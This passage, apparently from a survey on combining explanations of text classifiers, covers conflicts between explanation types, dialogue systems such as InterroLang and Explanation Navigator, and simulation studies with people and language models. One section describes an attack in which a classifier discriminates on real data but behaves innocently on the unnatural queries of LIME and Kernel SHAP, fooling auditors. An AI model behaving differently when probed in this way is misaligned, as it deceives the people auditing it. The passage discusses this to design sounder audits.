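The same idea can settle conflicts between different kinds of explanation, because each explanation implies a testable prediction about how the classifier would behave under other conditions.

| Kind of explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Removing the top word lowers the probability more than removing any other word | Remove each word in turn |
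| Counterfactual or adversarial example | The same change will flip the label in similar texts | Make the change in other texts |
| Influential example | The probability would be lower without this training text and others like it | Retrain several times with and without them |
| Rationale | Changing the stated reason affects the prediction more than changing anything else | Edit the stated reason and the other words separately |

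The counterfactual row covers more than the original edit because the result of that edit is already known. The influence row refers to a group of training texts because removing just one usually has too small an effect to measure in a few training runs.

1. Restate each explanation as a prediction about an edited input or a retrained classifier.
2. Check whether the predictions are incompatible. For example, a word's positive score doesn't contradict an edit that changes the word without flipping the label.
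3. If they are incompatible, choose a test on which they differ, and decide in advance which result would count against each explanation. Use several edits, not just one.
4. Run the test on the classifier being explained. Keep the explanations that pass, and narrow or drop those that fail.

Retraining is usually the test that takes the most computation. Testing one explanation can take ten training runs, five with a group of texts and five without it, and customers who reach a model through an API can't retrain it at all. When retraining isn't feasible, the report to the user should include both explanations, because choosing the more convincing one would not resolve the conflict. It should also mark the conflict as unresolved and name the test that would settle it. It might read: "The word scores passed a deletion test. The influence estimate is untested, because a test would take ten training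 runs." The report should also include any evidence that takes less computation, such as the effect of retraining only the last layer, labelled as a substitute.

### A rationale that omits the most important word

Suppose the toy classifier labels "best unpredictable comedy" positive, and a second model gives the rationale "Unpredictable comedies are funny." The rationale omits "best", even though "best" has the largest attribution score and replacing it with "finest" flips the label. The counterfactual test for rationales checks for such omissions, but the omission alone doesn't show whether the rest of the rationale is wrong.

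The sentence could support several predictions, and each has its own test:

| Prediction from the rationale | Edited text | P(positive) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability contributes | best comedy | 0.690 | Supported: the probability falls from 0.858 |
| An unpredictable comedy is enough | unpredictable comedy | 0.450 | Contradicted: the label becomes negative |
| It matters that the film is a comedy | best unpredictable drama | 0.769 | Weakly supported: the probability falls but the label stays positive |

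The rationale also suggests that unpredictability is a particular strength in comedies. But adding "unpredictable" raises the probability from 0.690 to 0.858 for "best comedy" and from 0.550 to 0.769 for "best drama". The increase is larger for the drama, and the underlying score rises by exactly 1.0 in both cases, so the classifier gives "unpredictable" no extra weight in comedies.

The rationale therefore identifies one word correctly but misdescribes how the classifier uses it. A corrected version should add "best" and drop the generalisation about comedies. With a neural classifier, it would also be important to try other replacements for "best". If "top" and "greatest" left the label positive and only "finest" flipped it, the flip would mainly reveal a problem with "finest". The rationale's omission of "best" would then be less serious, provided that removing the word also had little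 effect.

### An influential example with none of the highlighted words

Now suppose that the highlighted words are "best" and "unpredictable", but the most influential training example is "a warm, moving story", labelled positive. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, and there are several possible causes:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The highlight left out a word that both texts contain | Look at the scores of all the words, not just the top few |
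| The training text uses different words with a similar meaning | Put its words into the input in place of the highlighted ones and see whether the label stays the same |
| The texts share a form, such as their length or punctuation | Change that feature of the input and leave the wording alone |
| The training text affects many predictions | See whether it ranks highly for unrelated inputs, then use relative influence |
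| The result depends on the ranking method | Rank the training texts with a method of another type |
| The influence estimate is wrong | Retrain with and without the text and others like it |

The toy classifier shows how a training text can affect many predictions at once. None of the words in "a warm, moving story" has a weight, so the classifier gives the text's positive label a probability of only 0.182. Training on the text still raises the bias, which makes every prediction more positive. Its gradient product with the test text, "best unpredictable comedy", is 0.818 × 0.142 = 0.12, compared with 0.08 for an identical copy of the test text. As in the earlier example, the cosine of the gradients ranks the copy first, at 1.00 against 0.50.

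The choice of ranking method matters because each type defines similarity differently. Schoenegger and Roth found that word-matching methods picked up surface features of the prompts, while methods based on a model's internal representations seemed to pick up patterns of behaviour. An example that only one type ranks highly may still be relevant, but the user should know which type found it.

Retraining is best left until last. If the less demanding checks explain why the example ranks highly, both explanations can be accepted. If none of them does, the example should be marked as having an unknown connection to the prediction.

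### Showing only the flattering explanations

Having many explanations to choose from makes it easier to mislead people. Suppose a classifier relies on a word it shouldn't use, such as "women", and each explanation has a 10% chance of failing to show this. With 20 independent explanations, the chance that at least one fails to show it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real explanations are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a company that wanted a harmless-looking explanation would often find one.

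*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) warns that heatmaps are especially persuasive when someone has picked examples, perhaps unintentionally, that fit a story. But it also suggests that people check whether explanations match human intuition, which could encourage the same kind of selection.

Disagreement matters more when an explanation is used as evidence in a dispute. In the United States, lenders that refuse a loan must state their principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that ambiguity in post-hoc explanations can let providers choose explanations that are hard to contest. The same problem could arise when a platform removes a post and its author appeals.

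The best protection is to fix the selection rule before anyone sees the explanations. The rule should specify:

- the methods, their settings and the number of words to highlight
- which kind of explanation answers which question
- which tests each explanation must pass, and what happens if none passes
- how to handle conflicts, including when to stop testing

The company should then disclose how many explanations it generated, which ones it withheld and why, any departures from the rule, and any conflicts it could not resolve. Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers report the assumptions behind their attribution scores. Doing so would help here, because an auditor needs those details to reproduce the results.

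A fixed rule can still be a bad one, because a company could try many rules in private and publish the most flattering. An auditor should therefore also test the rule on new texts. Some classifiers may also defeat the explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but gets innocent-looking explanations from LIME and Kernel SHAP. The attack works because those methods query the model with unnatural inputs, on which the model can behave differently. An audit should therefore include fluent edits of real texts, chosen by someone other than the company.

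## Presenting several explanations to a user

A company that chooses its explanations by a fair rule can still mislead people by how it presents them. The three main ways to present several explanations are a dashboard, which shows them all on one screen, a fixed sequence, which shows them in an order the designer has chosen, and a dialogue, which lets the user ask for the next one.

### Mental load and the order of hypotheses

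Readers have to do the most work with a dashboard, because they must figure out which explanation answers which question while keeping the others in mind. They also have to decide what order to read the explanations in. In the credit-scoring interviews by Xuan and colleagues, one participant wrongly inferred from a curve that a feature had raised an applicant's score, then treated the feature's absence from the counterfactual as further proof. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution scores and ignored them.

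A fixed sequence presents explanations one at a time, in an order the designer chooses. The 2022 proposal recommends showing explanations that suggest a hypothesis before those that test it. With the film-review line, a user who saw the "finest" edit before the highlighted words would have no expectation for the edit to contradict. However, users can't get answers to unexpected questions or skip what they already know.

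A dialogue also keeps the load on users low and lets them follow up their own hypotheses, but they have to know what to ask. They may also check the wrong things, like the students in the Polyjuice study who mostly edited high-scoring words.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard with three chatbots. 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw no explanations, and the others could view five kinds. The dashboard showed one kind at a time, in tabs. One chatbot used menus, and a second also steered people back to the features behind their own first decision. The third used GPT-4 and accepted any typed question.

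| Presentation | Minutes spent | Final accuracy | Kept a correct first answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 22 | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 52 | 67% | 23% |
| Menu chatbot with steering | 45 | 64% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 | 63% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but every presentation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer. The GPT-4 chatbot was significantly worse than the dashboard in this respect. Its users were also the worst at naming the features that mattered most according to SHAP. According to the abstract, chatbots gave people a better understanding than the dashboard did, but the tests showed no significant improvement.

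There is also evidence for dialogue. In a 60-person study, *Conversational Explanations* (2025) found that comprehension improved when people could ask free-form questions about a static explanation. Their trust also rose, which is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. Neither study tested a fixed sequence, so the case for one rests on the argument about order.

### How InterroLang answers a question

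*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned the 2022 proposal into a working dialogue system for text classifiers. It adapted TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues had built for models of tabular data. TalkToModel translates a question into a formal command, runs it and inserts the result into a prepared reply. According to He and colleagues, most participants in TalkToModel's user study preferred it, and they also performed better with it.

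InterroLang handles a request such as "Show me a counterfactual for this sample" in four steps:

1. Parse the question. A BERT model with a small add-on network, called an adapter, recognises which operation the user wants. A second adapter picks out details, such as the ID of the text or the number of examples. The result is a command similar to a database query.
2. Run the operation. The system applies the matching explanation method or retrieves a stored result. It prepares all rationales in advance because generating them is slow.
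3. Fill a reply template. The system inserts the result into a prewritten sentence. This prevents a language model from inventing results, but makes the conversation less natural. Rationales are the exception, because a language model writes them in full.
4. Track the dialogue. The system remembers earlier operations and IDs, so it can tell which text "this sample" means. If two operations seem equally likely or a necessary detail is missing, it asks the user to clarify.

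The explanations come from methods with very different connections to the classifier:

| Kind of explanation | Method | What it uses from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Integrated gradients | Gradients |
| Counterfactual example | Polyjuice | Predictions, to check whether the label flips |
| Adversarial example | PWWS, a word-substitution attack | Predictions |
| Influential example | Semantic similarity between texts | Nothing |
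| Rationale | Dolly, a small language model, guided by examples from ChatGPT | The predicted label |

InterroLang replaces influence functions with semantic similarity because influence functions require so much computation. It measures similarity with a separate embedding model, whereas the method discussed earlier at least compared texts in the classifier's own last layer. Two classifiers with different weights would therefore get the same "similar examples", which can't show what either of them learned from the data. InterroLang's rationales also come from a second model that sees only the text and label, so they may not reflect the classifier's reasoning.

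In a sample dialogue from the paper, the classifier had to decide whether an interstate highway runs from coast to coast. The adversarial reply gives the classifier's original answer as "True", but the counterfactual reply gives it as "False". The top-scoring tokens include "disco", a fragment of "discontinuity", and the adversarial edit replaces "goes" with "die". A template reproduces an operation's output accurately even when that output is wrong or useless.

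### Parsing accuracy and user ratings

Feldhus and colleagues tested InterroLang on three classifiers. The first answered yes-or-no questions about a passage and was right 72% of the time. The second detected offensive tweets with 81% accuracy. The third sorted lines of conversation into types, such as questions and requests.

The parsers were compared on questions that participants asked during the user study. A parse counted as correct only if it matched the intended command exactly.

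| Parser | Parameters | Yes-or-no questions | Offensive tweets | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest known question | none | 34.0% | 30.3% | 32.5% |
| GPT-Neo, prompted with 20 examples | 2.7 billion | 72.5% | 67.1% | 70.4% |
| FLAN-T5, fine-tuned | 250 million | 74.2% | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| BERT with adapters | 110 million | 79.3% | 84.3% | 83.9% |

Even the best parser got about one question in five or six wrong, so in a dialogue the user may receive a fluent answer to a different question and not notice.

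Ten students of computer science or computational linguistics, all research assistants at the same institute, then tried the system and rated individual replies as positive or negative:

| Kind of explanation | Rated correct | Rated helpful | Rated satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 62.1% | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| Similar examples | 53.6% | 45.6% | 62.5% |
| Word or sentence scores | 55.9% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
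| Adversarial example | 61.9% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Counterfactual example | 40.0% | 27.0% | 21.6% |

Counterfactuals probably did badly because Polyjuice often failed to find an edit that flipped the label, so the result reflects Polyjuice more than counterfactuals in general. The students also couldn't check a rationale against the classifier's workings, so their "correct" ratings measure plausibility. A plain description of the dataset was the most helpful reply, at 87.3%. On a scale of 1 to 5, whole dialogues scored 3.3 to 3.5 for helpfulness and 2.5 to 3.1 for satisfaction.

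### The simulation study

A second study tested whether the explanations helped people work out a classifier's hidden label for a text. It had six participants, including four of the paper's authors. Each received nine texts, three per classifier, with six explanations per text listed in random order. After reading each explanation, they could guess the label or move on to the next explanation. They then rated the explanations they had used.

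| Explanation seen before the guess | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when rated helpful | Rated helpful | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 94.7% | 100% | 68.4% | 3.70 |
| Word scores | 91.4% | 93.1% | 82.9% | 3.85 |
| Sentence scores | 90.0% | 94.4% | 60.0% | 3.84 |
| Similar examples | 88.5% | 87.5% | 61.5% | 4.00 |
| Counterfactual example | 85.0% | 80.0% | 25.0% | 4.14 |
| Adversarial example | 84.0% | 85.7% | 56.0% | 4.00 |

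The paper doesn't report accuracy for each combination of explanations. If someone saw word scores, a counterfactual and a rationale before guessing correctly, that guess counts towards all three rows. The 94.7% is therefore the accuracy of guesses in dialogues that included a rationale, whatever else they included. There were only 54 guesses, so the gap between the best and worst rows is at most six guesses.

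Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people predict the label more reliably from a dialogue than from a single explanation. The study can't establish this, because nobody was limited to a single explanation and the paper doesn't report accuracy by number of turns. But these participants usually wanted more than one explanation before guessing. They took 188 turns for the 54 guesses, or about 3.5 per guess. The averages in the table are all higher than this because a long dialogue counts in more rows than a short one.

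The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because participants guessed the label of the same text that the explanations were about. A rationale that mentions "multiple instances of insults" reveals that the classifier labelled the tweet offensive, so the reader can guess correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by testing people on other inputs.

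### One model for every job

InterroLang relies on separate models to parse questions and write rationales. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina et al., 2024) replaces them with a single language model, which also makes the predictions. Because the same model chooses the label and writes the rationale, the rationale could at least draw on that model's internal states. Word scores come from separate software that offers four methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. LLMCheckup still uses embedding similarity instead of influence functions, and it still builds its replies from templates.

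The main technical advance was in parsing. An earlier method showed the language model only the example commands closest to the user's question, which could leave out the right operation. LLMCheckup first has the model choose from a list of all the operations, then uses a second prompt to fill in the details. On 119 test questions, this raised accuracy from 55.9% to 84.9% for Mistral 7B and from 67.2% to 88.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Stable Beluga 2, both of which are now old models.

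LLMCheckup also offers tutorials for different levels of expertise and suggests what to ask next. Its suggestions come from the same category as the last request, so a user who has just seen word scores may be offered a rationale. Editing the text would often be a better next step, because it could test the impression left by the scores. Wang and colleagues left user studies to future work.

### Language models that call explanation tools

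Newer systems let a language model decide which explanation tools to run. In *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025), the model drafts a plan of tool calls, which the user can check before the calls are run. If no existing tool fits the question, the model can write a new one. Users can therefore ask a wider range of questions, but someone has to check that the new code measures what it is supposed to. ECHO's tools are for tabular data, and Vanbrabant and colleagues demonstrated the system through case studies.

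*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot for people at risk of heart disease. GPT-4 Turbo calls one tool to generate counterfactuals and another to check whether the suggested changes are practical. In a study of 34 people, those who had used chatbots before made better use of the explanations than novices did.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also recommend rules that remove counterintuitive advice, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less. These rules protect patients, but they would be a mistake in a system for inspecting a classifier. If exercising less lowers the predicted risk, the model has a fault that a developer needs to see. A system that explains text classifiers should therefore keep edits that flip the label, even when they make no sense to a person.

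Some recent systems use the language model only to write up the evidence. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes a text classifier whose output is accompanied by keyword matches, LIME scores and SHAP scores. Phi-3-mini, a small language model, turns this evidence into a justification for a human reviewer. It can't change the label, but because it also reads the whole document, it could add reasons that the evidence doesn't support. The paper advises treating its explanations as diagnostic aids, not as a causal account of the decision.

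The user of such tools can also be a language model. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 can make up to five calls to tools that read another model's internal states, then predicts how that model would behave if its input were different. The researchers don't let it run the altered input, since this would reveal the answer. People with access to a text classifier don't have this restriction, so a dialogue system should run the classifier on the edit they ask about instead of predicting the result.

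### Correcting a misreading first

Routing each question to a suitable explanation doesn't necessarily correct a user's mistaken beliefs. Xuan and colleagues saw this in the last part of their interviews, when participants used a chatbot that did only this routing. One participant had assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual were the most important. The chatbot gave the right information, about attribution scores, but didn't point out the error, and the participant still believed it after reading the answer.

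Explanation Navigator, the system they built in response, keeps the original explanation on screen and handles each question in four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on screen can answer the question. For this, the system consults a written entry on the explanation's purpose, how it is produced and what it can't show.
3. If it can't answer the question, tell the user why.
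4. Show an explanation that can, and say why it fits.

GPT-5.1 interprets the questions, chooses the tools and writes the replies, while ordinary code computes the explanations. In a manual check of 100 questions, the model chose an appropriate tool for 83. This is close to the accuracy of InterroLang's best parser, although the two tests measured different things.

The online experiment with 316 people, mentioned earlier, tested two kinds of explanation for a credit-scoring model. One was feature attribution, and the other was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same. For each kind, one group saw only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group also used a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and a third used the full Navigator.

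Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation on screen gave enough information to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Explanation and type of question | Explanation only | Chatbot that points out limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
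| Curve, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Attribution, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

With the full Navigator, scores on the answerable questions rose by 12.8 points for attribution and 13.4 for the curve. They would have fallen if people had chosen "cannot tell" every time to score well on the unanswerable ones. The second explanation made a significant difference only on the unanswerable questions. Seeing where an answer can be found seems to help people recognise that the first explanation doesn't contain it.

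Some of the improvement over the first group may have come from the instructions. The chatbot users were told to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the first group. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because both groups had the same goal and took about the same time. No group used a chatbot that added a second explanation without pointing out the limits of the first, so the evidence that such a chatbot is insufficient comes only from the nine interviews.

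When the chatbot pointed out limits without offering anything further, people who used it with attribution rated the explanation as less detailed than the first group did, while those who used the full Navigator did not. Questions that went beyond the explanation on screen made up 77.5% of all questions to the chatbots, although the instructions encouraged them.

### A sample dialogue

The same approach applies to "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" and the toy classifier. In the table, the language model chooses the operation, ordinary code computes the result, and the last column gives the wording.

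| User's question | Operation chosen | Computed result | Wording of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this review positive? | Delete each word in turn | P(positive) is 0.858. It falls by 0.408 without "best", 0.168 without "unpredictable" and 0.041 without "comedy" | "Best" mattered most, followed by "unpredictable". |
| So would any word of praise do as well as "best"? | Point out the limit of the scores, then replace "best" with "finest" | P(positive) is 0.450, so the label is negative | The scores can't answer that, because they cover only words in the review. With "finest", the label changes to negative. |
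| Is that a mistake? | Ask the user to judge | None | Is the edited review still praise? If so, the classifier is wrong. |
| Why doesn't "finest" work? | Count the word in the training data | 0 occurrences | The classifier never saw "finest" in training, so it has no weight for the word. |
| Can you sum that up? | Compare two earlier results | 0.450 with "best" deleted and 0.450 with "finest" in its place | The classifier relies on "best" and treats "finest" like a missing word. |

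The second question shows a hypothesis the user formed from the word scores, and the system tests it immediately. If the first reply had added that the classifier recognises praise, it would have made an untested claim that the next result would have contradicted.

A word count is enough for the fourth question because the toy classifier has a separate weight for each word. A neural classifier might have learned "finest" from general text even if the word never occurred in its labelled training data, so the system would need to retrieve influential examples instead.

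The interface should display the operation and the computed result next to each reply. The user can then see if the system has answered a different question from the one they asked, and can check whether the wording overstates the result.

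## Testing whether a combination helps

A dialogue can give accurate replies about the words "best" and "finest" without helping the user predict the classifier's next label. Simulation tests measure this directly by having people predict the classifier's output on other texts. Few researchers have used such tests to compare a combination of explanations with its parts, and the best-known attempt on text was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

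### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal tested people on two classifiers, one for sentences from film reviews and one that predicted income from tables of personal data. Their forward test had four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the true labels and the classifier's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predict the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new examples, without looking back at the first set.
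3. They study the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They repeat their predictions for the new examples.

The change in accuracy between the second and fourth phases is the measured effect of the explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants predict the output for an edited text twice, first without explanations and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

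People can score well on these tests without understanding the classifier, so the tests need controls. The explained texts must differ from the test texts, a control that InterroLang's simulation study lacked. The explanation must also not give away the answer, which LIME's display did by including the predicted probability. A no-explanation baseline is needed too, because people can learn a lot from examples and predictions alone.

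The film-review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so guessing the true label every time would score 81% on an ordinary sample. Using equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions lowers that score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction, so always answering "no change" would also score 50%. Participants had to answer every item because, if they could skip the hard ones, a method that helped with only a few texts could appear excellent.

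Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw the examples a second time and answered the same questions again. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for some of the change.

### Four methods shown together

Hase and Bansal expected different methods to complement each other, so they tested four separately and in combination. LIME scored the words. Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of one word, under which the classifier nearly always makes the same prediction. The decision-boundary method showed edits that changed the classifier's prediction to the opposite label, and the prototype method showed a similar review and the words that made it similar.

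Thirty-two undergraduates gave just over 2,100 responses. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error, for both types of test together. Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on film reviews and 70.7% on the income data.

| Method | Change, film reviews | Change, income data | Rating from 1 to 7, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
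| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 4.47 |

On film reviews, the composite beat the next-best method by 0.1 points, but its true effect could be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 15. On the income data, participants improved by 11.3 points with LIME alone but by only 0.3 with the composite, which included LIME. The extra explanations may have distracted them, but the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance.

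Participants rated the composite among the best methods on both datasets, but their ratings did not show which explanations helped. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A company that chose explanations by user ratings could therefore pick a combination that people like but learn nothing from.

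Combining explanations can fail when none of them gives the information people need, as one test item shows. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Participants had to predict its label for a version that replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". The classifier labelled this version negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants saw explanations. Anchor's rule consisted of the word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the new text. LIME gave the replaced words tiny weights, which suggested that changing them wouldn't matter. The decision-boundary edit used different replacements, and it was hard to tell whether they were similar enough to be relevant.

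The composite also covered only part of the pool that Feldhus and colleagues proposed, leaving out influence functions and rationales. Its prototypes resemble influential examples, but the method chooses them by similarity, and they come from a separate model built on the classifier's internal features. The test therefore can't show whether tracing a prediction to its training data, or adding a written reason, would improve on word scores and edits.

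### How many responses an answer needs

The usual formula for comparing two groups shows why a gain of 3.8 points leaves the question open. Suppose that 63% of predictions are correct without explanations and 67% are correct with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.04² ≈ 2,226

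The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A standard correction for counts raises the result to about 2,280, so 2,300 independent responses per group is a reasonable target. Hase and Bansal had 320 responses for the composite on film reviews.

The study compared the same people before and after, which usually takes fewer responses than comparing separate groups, so its own margin of error is a fairer guide to what it could detect. A margin of 11.1 points implies a standard error of 5.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain, the true gain would have to be 2.8 times the standard error, or about 16 points. Few explanation methods have achieved gains that large with people.

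The formula also assumes that responses are independent, which they aren't when one person gives many of them. Some people are better at the task than others, so each further answer from the same person adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 32 answers per person and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.55. Each group then needs about 5,900 responses, or 184 people, instead of the 72 people that the simple formula suggests. Detecting a gain of 10 points is much easier. It takes about 340 independent responses, or 27 people per group after the same adjustment.

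### Tests with a language model as the reader

Groups of that size are expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models make the predictions instead. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, now an old model, to predict how likely two small language models were to answer "yes" to questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring. The questions had no objectively correct answers, so GPT-4 could not score well just by knowing the right ones. For each test question, it saw ten similar questions and the small model's answers to them, with or without explanations. The test questions also contained details absent from the examples, so copying the closest answer was less likely to work.

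Mills and colleagues measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the actual probability of "yes", y, with the predicted one, ŷ:

error = y log(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))

No kind of explanation reliably reduced the average error for the small models. Without explanations, it was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With word scores, counterfactuals or rationales, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. For scale, predicting 0.6 when the true value is 0.8 gives an error of about 0.09. The counterfactuals in this test were existing questions with clearly different answers, so the result may not apply to edits written for a particular text.

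Mills and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all. They replaced the small model with a linear formula of five variables and wrote accurate explanations of it by hand. A rough description of each variable's effect lowered GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. Ten people also made predictions for a sample of the questions, and none of the explanations clearly helped them overall. The explanations therefore seem to be more of a problem than the reader. Mills and colleagues tested each kind of explanation separately, so their results show only that each kind was weak on its own.

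Hong and Roth tested a small combination when they turned attribution scores into sentences. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini received a model's answer to the first question and predicted the model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

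| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-scoring sentence plus top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Adding the top words to the top sentence, both from the same attribution method, made the explanation less useful than the sentence alone for all three models, and nearly halved the gain for Llama. The amount of text alone doesn't explain this, because giving the predictor three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, while adding more sentences and words together lowered it slightly. The words may have drawn the predictor's attention to the first answer when it needed the wider context for the second question.

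The large gains from reasoning are also weaker evidence than they appear. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's reasoning and asked it about the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model. For example, one piece of reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, so a question about the latter had no answer. This reveals little about how a particular model works. The same explanations may also be less helpful for text classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. The task here was question answering, where a passage can contain the answer to the next question.

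As a second check, Hong and Roth trained small "student" models to imitate the original ones, with and without explanations. Only reasoning explanations consistently improved the students. For explanations based on attribution scores, the two tests agreed weakly or ranked the results in opposite orders.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on text classifiers. It compared LIME scores, rationales and "concepts", which are lists of words that describe patterns inside the classifier. The predictors were language models with up to 15 billion parameters. With Qwen3.5 9B as the predictor, the concepts and LIME scores gave small but statistically significant gains.

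The predictors often seemed to solve the classification task themselves. On several datasets, a predictor that was given the label names but no examples or explanations matched the classifier more than 70% of the time. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the true label would have matched it only 50% of the time. The predictor must therefore have given the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of its errors, possibly because some texts mislead both models in the same way.

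Average scores can fail to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" label with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another linked it to "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods had the same average score, 0.712.

Hiding the label names behind codes such as "Class_0" does not solve the problem. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that gave only the original name of the predicted label. It contained nothing about the classifier's reasoning, but it beat every real concept method because it revealed what the codes meant to the predictor. A combination would be especially likely to benefit from this flaw, since each added explanation could also reveal the codes. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a fake explanation as a baseline, using several predictors and choosing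 tasks that are hard to solve directly. The gains from explanations were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

### What changes when people read the explanations

Results from models that predict another model's answers may not carry over to people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested both kinds of predictor on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Explanations raised the accuracy of a strong model predictor by about 15 percentage points and that of a weaker one by about 31. The 28 human participants, who predicted GPT-4's answers, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. The model predictors could decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from answering more often. Their answers also matched people's only about 60% of the time on the same questions.

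People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. One participant read that mail carriers had a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. The explanation was persuasive, but it didn't establish what the model would say about police officers. Combining several plausible explanations could raise confidence further without improving anyone's predictions.

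A simulation test measures whether people can predict the model, but in practice they also have to decide when to accept its output. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this with 208 people and a language model that labelled claims true or false using two documents. Everyone could open the documents. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

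| Group | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The last column shows how well people told good verdicts from bad ones, which barely varied. Warren and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanation type on how often people used the verdicts, but it did affect how people checked them. Of those without written reasons, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with them. Participants still rated the reasons as helpful. A written explanation can therefore replace checking even when it has no measurable effect on people's decisions.

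Because everyone had access to the documents, the study can't show whether documents and reasons work better together than either does alone. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) made that comparison and found no benefit from adding an explanation to retrieved passages. When the explanation was wrong, people did best with passages alone, judging 54% of claims correctly, compared with 43% with both and 35% with the explanation alone. Adding passages to a wrong explanation seems to have helped somewhat, although the 8-point difference was not significant. Reading both took 2.7 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for passages alone and 1.0 for the explanation alone.

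These results apply only indirectly to the four kinds of explanation, because retrieved documents are evidence about the claim rather than explanations of how the model works. They still suggest that one misleading part can make a combination worse than its best part. Rationales pose the greatest risk of this because they are the easiest of the four to read and the hardest to check.

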